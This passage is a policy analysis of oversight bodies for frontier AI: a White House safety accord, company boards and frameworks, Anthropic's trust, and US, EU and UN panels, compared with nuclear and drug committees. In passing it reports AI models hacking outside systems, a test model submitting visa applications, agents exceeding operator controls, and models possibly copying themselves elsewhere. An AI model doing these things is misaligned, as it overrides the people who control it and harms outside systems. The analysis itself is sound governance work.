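| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess separately whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Oversee the other three, receive their reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems |

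The first layer includes training, so the Accord covers more than release decisions. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the wording about hacking to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that year and to one that Meta disclosed.

The fourth layer is useful because the committee hears from the people running the controls as well as from the auditors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who hear only from executives may never learn of such warnings.

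But the outside auditor's task is narrow. A company might build a monitor that reliably catches three kinds of bad behaviour. An auditor could truthfully tell the committee that the monitor works as intended, even if the real danger is a fourth kind that it wasn't designed to detect. Someone also has to judge whether what the company intended was adequate, and the Accord doesn't give that job to anyone in particular.

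It also doesn't require a company to send a model to the committee before release, or explicitly let the committee stop a release. A determined committee could still claim that power, since "ensure" is a strong word and directors can usually give executives orders, but a committee could also just read the reports, ask for improvements and let the release go ahead.

### What the Accord leaves out

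The Accord doesn't define independence. Depending on the definition, a director might qualify by not being an executive, by owning no shares, or by having no obligations to whoever controls the board. The choice of definition matters at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power and can effectively choose the directors who would oversee him.

US law has set stricter rules for financial audits since 2002. At most companies listed on an American stock exchange, the board's audit committee must hire and supervise the outside auditor itself, and its members can't take consulting fees from the company. The Accord could have included both rules. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia already follow them for their financial audits.

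The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish the auditor's findings, the committee's membership or any disagreement between the committee and the executives. The signatories declared that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but the public will see only what each company decides to release. Business Standard adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things.

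There is no penalty for ignoring the Accord, which Hindustan Times describes as not legally enforceable. A company that falsely claimed to have followed it might still break laws against deceiving customers, but only if the claim was specific enough to be proved false.

The original text had no deadlines either. On December 3, 2026, members of the White House's AI task force met with the companies and announced deadlines, as Reuters reported.

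| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place; "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

Under this timetable, executives could hire the auditor a month before the committee first meets, and the committee would then depend on an auditor it didn't choose. The agenda for that first meeting is also modest, since a company can comply with the Accord and still be about to release a dangerous model.

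Reuters' report doesn't name a committee at any company. OpenAI can cite its foundation's existing committee, but none of the other five signatories is publicly known to have named one in response to the Accord by early December. For some of them, it isn't obvious which board should name the committee. xAI signed in September, but Reuters lists SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, at the December meeting. Google is a subsidiary, so an independent committee would probably have to come from Alphabet's board.

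### The case for starting with a voluntary agreement

The Accord began with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, one of the companies it covers. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, cites a source who said that Zuckerberg started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. According to an account relayed in NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. He then spoke to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about principles that the large companies could all accept, and circulated a draft.

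Zuckerberg called the accord "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". That defence has some force against the objection that the companies were writing their own rules, because Congress would probably have taken months or years to agree on anything similar, and the companies were already having incidents. The text also acknowledges that it may make sense to turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise called it "a start", according to Basu, while the President's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

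Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has made these commitments, though both develop their own AI models.

AI Central argues that the Accord asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded. Amodei, for instance, had called for slower development and for outside evaluators embedded in the companies. According to the newsletter, every signatory already has all four layers, so the Accord costs them nothing. If Congress required the same measures, smaller competitors would have to pay to build what the six already have. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the agreement "a recipe for disaster".

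The newsletter gives little evidence that every signatory already has all four layers. A company can have some outside evaluations and a board that discusses AI without having a named committee that receives the evaluators' reports. Whether the complaint about smaller competitors is valid depends on how Congress writes a law. The Accord addresses companies with frontier models, which are very expensive to train, so a law limited to the same companies would burden few small firms.

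The objection that the commitments are weak is much stronger. The six companies could meet every date in the December timetable without telling the public anything about how safe a particular model is. Still, the Accord has some value even if the committees achieve little at first, because it would give a regulator or Congress a specific body at each company on which to impose duties, such as publishing its advice.

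### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a further protection against commercial pressure. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Its power was to grow in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised money, until it could elect a majority of the board.

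The trustees are not supposed to have a financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company. The first five were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined OpenAI's board.

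Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left the following April for a government job. The trustees did not add anyone until June 2025, when Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, joined. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, followed in January 2026. An empty seat on the Trust does less immediate harm than one on the Energy Department's nuclear safety board, because the remaining trustees can still choose directors. But a vacancy leaves fewer people to judge whether the directors are doing well, and the Trust lost a technical specialist when Christiano left.

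The trustees appointed Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both know how to run a technology company, but neither made his career in AI safety, so they would need expert advice to judge difficult test results.

A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this as a safeguard in case the arrangement failed, but investors could also use it to weaken the Trust. Basu reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned public offering sets out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who buy at that price may be less patient with a trust that slows the company down, though their influence will depend on their shares' voting rights.

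### Choosing directors and reviewing models

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a new model on Friday, and on Wednesday a trustee reads the test results and thinks the safeguards are inadequate. The trustee can object, but the Trust's main power is over who sits on the board. The Trust could try to replace a director and then wait for the new board to overrule the chief executive, but the model would probably be in use by then.

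Anthropic's Trust has long-term influence through the directors it chooses, who can replace the chief executive and set the company's priorities. This helps decide who is accountable, but it doesn't ensure that anyone examines a particular model. The President has similar influence over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by choosing its members. That choice affects every later decision they make, including whether they listen to their advisers, but it doesn't show whether a particular reactor's cooling system works.

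Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They had to share those decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The board also had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. As advisers, the trustees could object to a release but could not veto it.

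Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. Under that version of the policy, the officer also received reports of possible violations and had to tell the board about serious ones. Naming one person makes it easier to know whom to ask when something goes wrong. However, the officer both helped make the decision and checked that the company followed its rules, and a co-founder has a large financial interest in the company's success.

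The version that took effect in February 2026 introduced a requirement that outside experts review Anthropic's Risk Reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic must write these reports, which explain the dangers its models pose and why it thinks it is managing them. The experts should understand AI safety research and have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions, and their review is meant to be public.

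This comes closer to the US reactor safety committee's letters than anything in the Accord, because outsiders judge the company's reasoning and the public can read their conclusions. The weaknesses are that Anthropic chooses the reviewers, wrote the conditions that trigger a review, and can change the policy. A critical review wouldn't stop a release by itself, but the directors would have to explain why they had allowed the release, and the Trust could consider their answer when it next chose directors.

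### What the other four companies have published

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia each published a safety framework or risk assessment for frontier models in 2025. Some of these documents identify a reviewing body more clearly than others.

| Company | Who reviews | Named people | Stated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, including one on AGI safety and one on responsibility and safety | Shane Legg leads the first; Lila Ibrahim and Helen King co-chaired the second in 2025 | Must find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level |
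| Meta | A leadership team, advised by research and product staff | None | Can approve a release, demand more testing or require more safeguards |
| xAI | Staff designated as "risk owners" | None | Responsible for reducing the risks assigned to them |
| Nvidia | Separate risk management teams | None | Can intervene in development schedules and launch decisions |

Google DeepMind gives the most detail about its oversight bodies. On paper, its councils have more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because a model at one of the critical levels needs a council's approval, while OpenAI's chief executive can ignore his advisers. But the council members it names are all senior employees, and the framework doesn't include a quorum, a full list of members or a rule for publishing dissent. The company also chooses the council for each decision.

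Meta's leadership team both reviews and decides, so it has no separate adviser whose objections it must answer. xAI's risk owners have responsibilities but are not a committee. The Nvidia teams' power to intervene in a launch could be substantial, but outsiders don't know who can overrule them. None of these arrangements includes the directors that the Accord's fourth layer calls for. They belong mainly to the first two layers, and a board committee could get evidence from them.

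Meta also has a different kind of outside body, the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, and Meta has promised to respond to the board's wider policy recommendations within 60 days. Meta hasn't given the board authority over the release of AI models.

Two days after the companies signed the Accord, the Oversight Board published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to people building AI. The board has an interest in promoting independent oversight, since that is its business. Even so, Meta could copy the 60-day promise for its new safety committee without much difficulty, and for model releases it should promise an answer before the release.

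### The proposed standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a joint organisation that could address one of the Accord's largest gaps, the lack of a common standard for auditors to use. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a US standards body for AI. He said it could be either a partnership with the government or an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

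Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Amodei publicly called for cooperation on testing and auditing in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September the body had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

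Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of that reporting, adds that the three companies had approached two possible chief executives, Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the White House on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who had directed its science and technology office. The new organisation would turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards. The companies had not decided whether it would also test models. People involved in the plan thought the government's testing centre might lack the technical capacity and money to test the most advanced models.

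Whether the organisation only set standards or also tested models would affect the board committees. With a good common standard, an auditor could tell a committee that the company's monitor was inadequate, even if it worked as the company intended. If the organisation also ran tests, the committees could compare results across companies, but the organisation's staff might then be judging models from the companies that paid them.

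The comparison with FINRA makes the plan sound stronger than it is. FINRA is a private body, but US law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join, and it can fine them or bar people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the AI companies first wanted federal oversight. Without federal oversight, a developer that disliked a standard could leave the Standards Authority.

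The proposed authority may also duplicate work under the Accord, whose six signatories have all agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The authority has only three founders, and Meta, xAI and Nvidia might not accept standards written by their competitors. By early December there was no public sign that the authority had launched or chosen a chief executive, but the December timetable requires the companies to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The first auditors may therefore have to start work before the authority has written any standards.

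## Government and international panels on AI

Most government panels on AI advise on policy and never examine a particular model. The main exceptions are government testing centres, whose staff run experiments, and a European panel that can issue a warning about a single model.

| Body | Looks at particular AI systems? | Access to models | Who gets its advice or findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee (US) | No | None under its statute | President and Congress |
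| Homeland Security's AI board (US, 2024–25) | No | None | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Only after incidents, so far | None of its own announced | President and his chief of staff |
| Federal testing centre (US) | Yes | If the developer agrees | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |
| Governor's expert advisers (California) | No | None announced | State agencies |
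| Scientific panel (EU) | Yes, if it suspects a serious risk | Through the European Commission | European Commission |
| Scientific panel (UN) | No | None | UN member states |
| House of Commons committee (UK) | No | None | Parliament and the government |

### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in a January 2021 law. Under the U.S. Code section of the same name, the Commerce Secretary appoints members from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories. They advise the President on thirteen subjects, including American competitiveness, the workforce, the state of the science, and whether the government's AI programme deals adequately with safety and legal issues. Reviewing a particular AI system is not one of the thirteen, and the statute gives members no right to documents or models.

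The National AI Advisory Committee had to report to the President and ten congressional committees by January 2022, and at least once every three years after that. It missed the first deadline because it had no members yet. According to *National AI Advisory Committee*, a page on the government's AI website, the members first met in May 2022 and produced their first annual report a year later.

The page lists 25 members, who divided into five working groups. They included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Having such members would be a serious conflict of interest on a committee that reviewed one company's model. It is easier to accept when the subject is national policy, and this committee also included a trade union official and several academics.

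The law also requires a subcommittee on law enforcement. Its ten members included an assistant police chief, the head of AI at Palantir and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. The subcommittee covered bias (including in facial recognition), data security, how police can adopt AI without abusing it, and legal standards. It advises the President directly, so the usual exemption from holding open meetings probably doesn't apply to it.

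Some of the committee's advice was sensible and early. In November 2023 it recommended a system for reporting harmful AI incidents, which the White House was still designing three years later. In January 2025 it approved ten priorities for the new administration. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* reports that these included more money for the government's AI Safety Institute, the testing body that has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was still tiny in November 2026.

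This committee has more legal protection than most. Congress exempted it from the rule that ends most federal committees after two years. Because it advises the President, the Federal Advisory Committee Act's limited duty to respond should also apply to its public reports. However, all the members' terms listed on the page had ended by April 2025, and those of the subcommittee's members had ended by March 2026. Like the Energy Department's nuclear safety board, the committee can remain legally established but do no work if nobody is appointed to it.

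### The Homeland Security board

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board had more famous members but lasted a much shorter time. The department announced it in April 2024 with 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Homeland Security Secretary, chaired it. Its job was to advise him on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport.

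That November the department published a voluntary framework, written with the board's help, that divided responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The board did not test or review individual models.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. President Trump also revoked President Biden's executive order calling for the board. No statute required the board, so the department could end it without asking Congress.

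### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, consists mainly of senior officials. It adopted its charter at its first meeting, on October 15, 2026, which started a 120-day period, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends on February 12, 2027. However, the White House could extend the task force or give its functions to an agency, according to the Hindustan Times article *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

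The task force has three committees and a working group on the White House Accord. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* is the source for the leaders listed below.

| Group | Leader | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Accord working group | Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director | Putting the Accord into practice |
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology | A system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems |
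| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office | Risks to essential services |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Coordinating the Justice Department, the trade commission and other agencies |

Clayton chairs the task force, and the other three committee leaders are his vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force must send Trump and the White House chief of staff a report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation.

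The charter lists two people from outside the administration, the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, as external participants. That label could have legal consequences because the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover groups made up wholly of federal officials, and in 2005 a federal appeals court held that outsiders without a vote or veto don't count as members. If Sacks and Rice have neither, the task force can probably consult them in private.

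Some staffing choices are puzzling. The head of the personnel office leads the work on critical infrastructure, while the task force leaves out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which specialises in it. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that experts warned this could make it harder to work with the companies that run the infrastructure. The leadership has already changed. In November Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced Cairncross as cyber director, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. By then Stephen Miller had become chief of staff, replacing one of the two people due to receive the findings.

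The task force deals with particular systems after something goes wrong. Its first case involved a test model from Anthropic that submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing.

The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate investigations and lawsuits and act as the department's main contact with the White House group. Its members are department officials, including some from the FBI. They may learn a good deal about a model involved in a legal violation, but they won't review it before release.

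The White House task force has so far let industry lead on prevention. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that it would treat companies as the main managers of risk. The charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report security breaches, but members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. In a letter reported the day before that meeting, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

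Clayton expects safeguards to develop through dialogue and points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk. Both agencies have legal powers over the firms they supervise, so the comparison also supports the senators' position. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

The task force's December 3 meeting with the Accord's signatories produced a technical judgment as well as deadlines. AI companies had recently made discoveries that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that protects data. According to Reuters, the White House said officials and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. That may be right, but outsiders can't check it without the reasons, which the reactor safety committee would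 have published.

### The risk report from the President's science advisers

The task force has also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an actual advisory committee made up mostly of outside experts. The report will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last area could include who must answer for a release, though the White House hasn't explained the phrase.

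Sacks, who co-chairs the council and was previously Trump's AI adviser, will lead the study. In September he suggested that fears about AI were overblown, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to choose people who understand catastrophic risk would tend to select members who are already worried. Putting Sacks in charge raises the opposite problem. He may change his mind when he sees the evidence, but readers will have good reason to wonder whether the study gave the worrying evidence enough weight. The council could reassure them by publishing its evidence and letting members attach dissents, as the reactor committee does.

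The council had not published a finished report by early December 2026, when more than two months of the 120-day period remained. The deadlines for companies to hire auditors and set minimum standards for their controls both fall before that period ends, so companies may have to design their controls without the government's main study of what could go wrong.

### Who the federal testing centre reports to

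CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, comes closer than any other federal body to reviewing models. It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and has a role in the administration's system for testing them before release. In the terms used for reactors and medicines, it is an auditor rather than an adviser. Developers take part voluntarily. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes a similar voluntary arrangement that lets intelligence agencies screen models before release.

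The Information reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI.

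In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Speaking anonymously to protect the centre's current staff, they said the White House arrangement was informal. Critics worried that the White House might politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy group, said the administration should publicly explain its decisions on model safety and wasn't doing so.

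Others thought the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money by moving closer to the President. It would benefit from both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since.

Both sides may be right, because a centre needs money to run tests and freedom to publish the results, and it can have one without the other. The argument for keeping it close to the White House would be stronger if the money had arrived, and Congress can increase the budget without changing who the staff report to. Cairncross's departure has already shown one weakness of the arrangement, since a reporting line that depends on particular White House officials can change whenever they leave.

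Whether a body publishes its work is a good practical test of its independence. In August members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It has still published other work, including voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing, issued on October 16 with the National Security Agency and CISA, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's controls. It also covers near misses and advises companies to assess the risks before starting a training run.

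That definition would help a safety committee decide which incidents it must review, but general guidance doesn't help anyone judge a particular model. If the centre finds a serious problem and keeps the results private, the developer may be the only one outside government who knows. Under the voluntary arrangement, the centre also cannot stop a release.

Paul Christiano, the centre's head of safety from 2024 to 2026, still advises it and also serves on OpenAI's board safety committee (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Few people know both sides as well as he does. But if the centre tests an OpenAI model, he shouldn't advise on the test and then help oversee the company's response. A published recusal rule specifying which role he steps back from would resolve this conflict.

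### California's advisers

California has gone further than the federal government towards requiring outside checks. On September 23, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom named four experts to advise on recommendations required by his executive order on AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists them:

- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who later became the first White House chief digital officer
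- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science and technology office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the federal AI Safety Institute

They will consider whether California should require AI companies to host independent verifiers, who would check the companies' safety frameworks and assess their safety tests. They will also consider an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for frontier models. Another question is whether the state's definition of a critical safety incident should cover losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack.

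These are policy questions, and Newsom's announcement doesn't mention access to any model. The state's Government Operations Agency will convene the experts in consultation with the governor's emergency services office. The announcement doesn't give the experts a vote or require a public response to their advice.

None of the four was introduced as an employee of a frontier developer, which is a clear advantage when they decide how much outsiders should see. Advising on the shutoff may require other expertise. A company can stop a model on its own computers, but that does not help if the model has copied itself elsewhere or someone has stolen it. The advisers will need engineers who can explain which of these cases a shutoff would cover, and the best qualified may work for the companies.

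*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's frontier AI law into practice, also deals with the difficulty of regulating AI with limited evidence. The 2025 law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it, which government bodies can use to check the companies' claims. The case for this approach is that governments know too little to write detailed rules, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that produces evidence should help with both problems.

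Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that could fully automate AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's early choices could spread.

The Carnegie report also shows how quickly experts move between AI companies and the bodies that check them. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. Any state that wants a standing committee will have to recruit from the same small group, and would be wise to write its conflict-of-interest rules before it does.

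### The European Union's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission on general-purpose AI models. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can help develop ways of testing models, but its most unusual power is to issue a "qualified alert" under Article 90.

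The procedure works as follows.

1. The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on the most powerful models.
2. It sends the Commission an alert with the facts and its reasons.
3. The Commission informs a board of representatives from the member states and can investigate. It can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it, including members of the panel.
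4. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The panel can't itself demand a model or documents from a developer, but it can ask the Commission to request information it needs. Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it can also decide to do nothing.

Among these bodies, this power to issue alerts is the closest to the reactor safety committee's old power to choose its own topics. Neither the Commission nor the developer has to refer a model first, so a developer can't avoid scrutiny by declining to ask for advice. An alert also goes to a regulator that can order a recall, which makes it more effective than a letter to a chief executive. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models took effect in August 2026.

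The alert's main weakness is that European experts must first suspect a problem, and they may never learn about one that a developer has kept private. The reactor committee, by contrast, reviews every new commercial reactor, including those that look safe. The Act also deals mainly with models on the EU market. The models in the Hugging Face breach were still in testing, and an alert about a model at that stage would probably have a weaker legal basis.

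### The UN panel and the British committee

The United Nations' scientific panel has much less to do with release decisions. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Governments then discuss the report at a global meeting on AI governance. The panel can form working groups, but it has no right to test models and no regulator to warn.

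This design is reasonable for a body that serves nearly every country, because governments that disagree about regulation may still accept the same summary of the evidence. An annual report will be too slow to help anyone decide on a particular release, but it could give national committees a common starting point.

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by a House of Commons committee, addressed access to models, verification of companies' claims and a power to stop dangerous development. Commons committees, which are made up of members of Parliament, can call witnesses and publish evidence. By convention, the government replies to their reports within about two months, sooner than American law requires for presidential committees, but it can reject all of their recommendations.

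Testing, access and the power to stop development belong together. Testers need access to check a company's claims, and a failed check has little effect if nobody can act on it. However, anyone with the power to stop development would be a decision-maker, and would have to answer for using that power too late or without good cause.

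## Comparing the committees, and the published proposals for AI review boards

The committees differ most in what has to be sent to them and in what happens after they give advice.

| Body | What must go to it | Who appoints and removes members | Subcommittees, or who else gathers evidence | Publication | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor safety committee | Every application for a new commercial reactor | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Three subcommittees; the full committee must deliberate on their work | Reports and added comments | No general duty; the agency replies by custom |
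| British nuclear company committees | Major plant changes, and anything the regulator names | The company; the regulator can have a member removed | Only a properly constituted meeting can give advice | Minutes go to the regulator, not the public | The company must give the regulator its reasons for rejecting advice |
| US nuclear company boards | Set by each company | The company | A plant committee, whose work the board examines | No general rule | No general rule |
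| Energy Department's nuclear safety board | Nothing; it chooses its subjects | The President, with Senate approval | Its own staff | Recommendations and the Secretary's responses | The Secretary must accept or reject, with reasons |
| NASA's safety panel | Whatever NASA refers | NASA's Administrator | Members visit NASA centres and contractors | Annual report | None; NASA replies by custom |
| FDA drug committees | Whatever the FDA refers | FDA | FDA staff and the drug company write briefing papers | Votes and minutes | None |
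| OpenAI's advisory group | Every frontier model planned for release, and some internal agents | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI staff | OpenAI's reasons for major releases, but not necessarily the advice | None |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | Important changes to the governance framework; it can demand reports | Presumably the OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI staff | None required | None, but it can halt a release itself |
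| Google DeepMind's councils | The safety case for a model at a critical capability level | Google DeepMind | Company staff | No rule for publishing dissent | None, but general release needs a council's approval |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Risk Reports, in circumstances Anthropic defined | Anthropic | They rely on Anthropic's report | Reviews are meant to be public | None |
| White House Accord board committees | Reports on the company's controls | Each company's board | An internal team and an outside auditor | None required | None, but the committee must ensure that someone fixes problems |
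| EU scientific panel | Nothing; it can issue an alert | European Commission | The Commission can request information for it | Alerts go to the Commission | None; the Commission may act |
| UN scientific panel | Nothing; it doesn't review models | General Assembly | It can form working groups | Annual report | None; governments discuss the report |

### What the older committees share and the AI bodies lack

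None of the older committees can stop the work it reviews. Their strength is that someone besides the decision-maker usually learns what they advised. Anyone can look up an FDA committee's vote, Congress receives the NASA panel's annual report, and the British regulator reads the minutes of a nuclear company's committee. An official who rejects the advice can't easily pretend that nobody objected. Committees at American nuclear companies are the exception, because no general rule requires their doubts to be reported outside the company. Most bodies inside AI companies are in a similar position.

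None of the older committees has all three protections: compulsory referral, publication and a requirement that its advice be answered. The reactor committee has the first two, but the agency has no general duty to answer it. The Energy Department must answer its board publicly, but the board has to find the problems itself. A British company must refer major matters to its committee and explain any rejected advice to the regulator, but not to the public. The NASA and FDA committees have little protection beyond publicity. These gaps probably exist because Congress wrote most of the American rules after particular failures and dealt mainly with what had gone wrong each time.

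OpenAI's advisory group is the most similar to the reactor committee in how matters are referred to it, but OpenAI can keep the group's advice private and reject it without explanation. OpenAI's board committee and Google DeepMind's councils can block a release, which none of the older committees can do, but their published rules don't require anyone to disclose how they used that power. Anthropic's outside reviewers are supposed to publish, but Anthropic wrote the conditions for a review. None of these companies' frameworks gives an outsider a say over who sits on the committee, a power the British regulator has.

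The lack of board committees to oversee risk was a known gap before the Accord. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 25 percent on whether its board had a committee overseeing all decisions involving risk. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the board had a role but no designated risk committee. The policy also committed the company to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its main procedures. Such a review is useful, but it may not catch bad decisions that follow those procedures.

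### Inside the company or outside it?

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) appears to be the first systematic account of the choices a company faces in designing such a board. It covers what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it needs. Earlier work, chiefly a white paper by the consultancy Accenture, had covered only a few of these choices.

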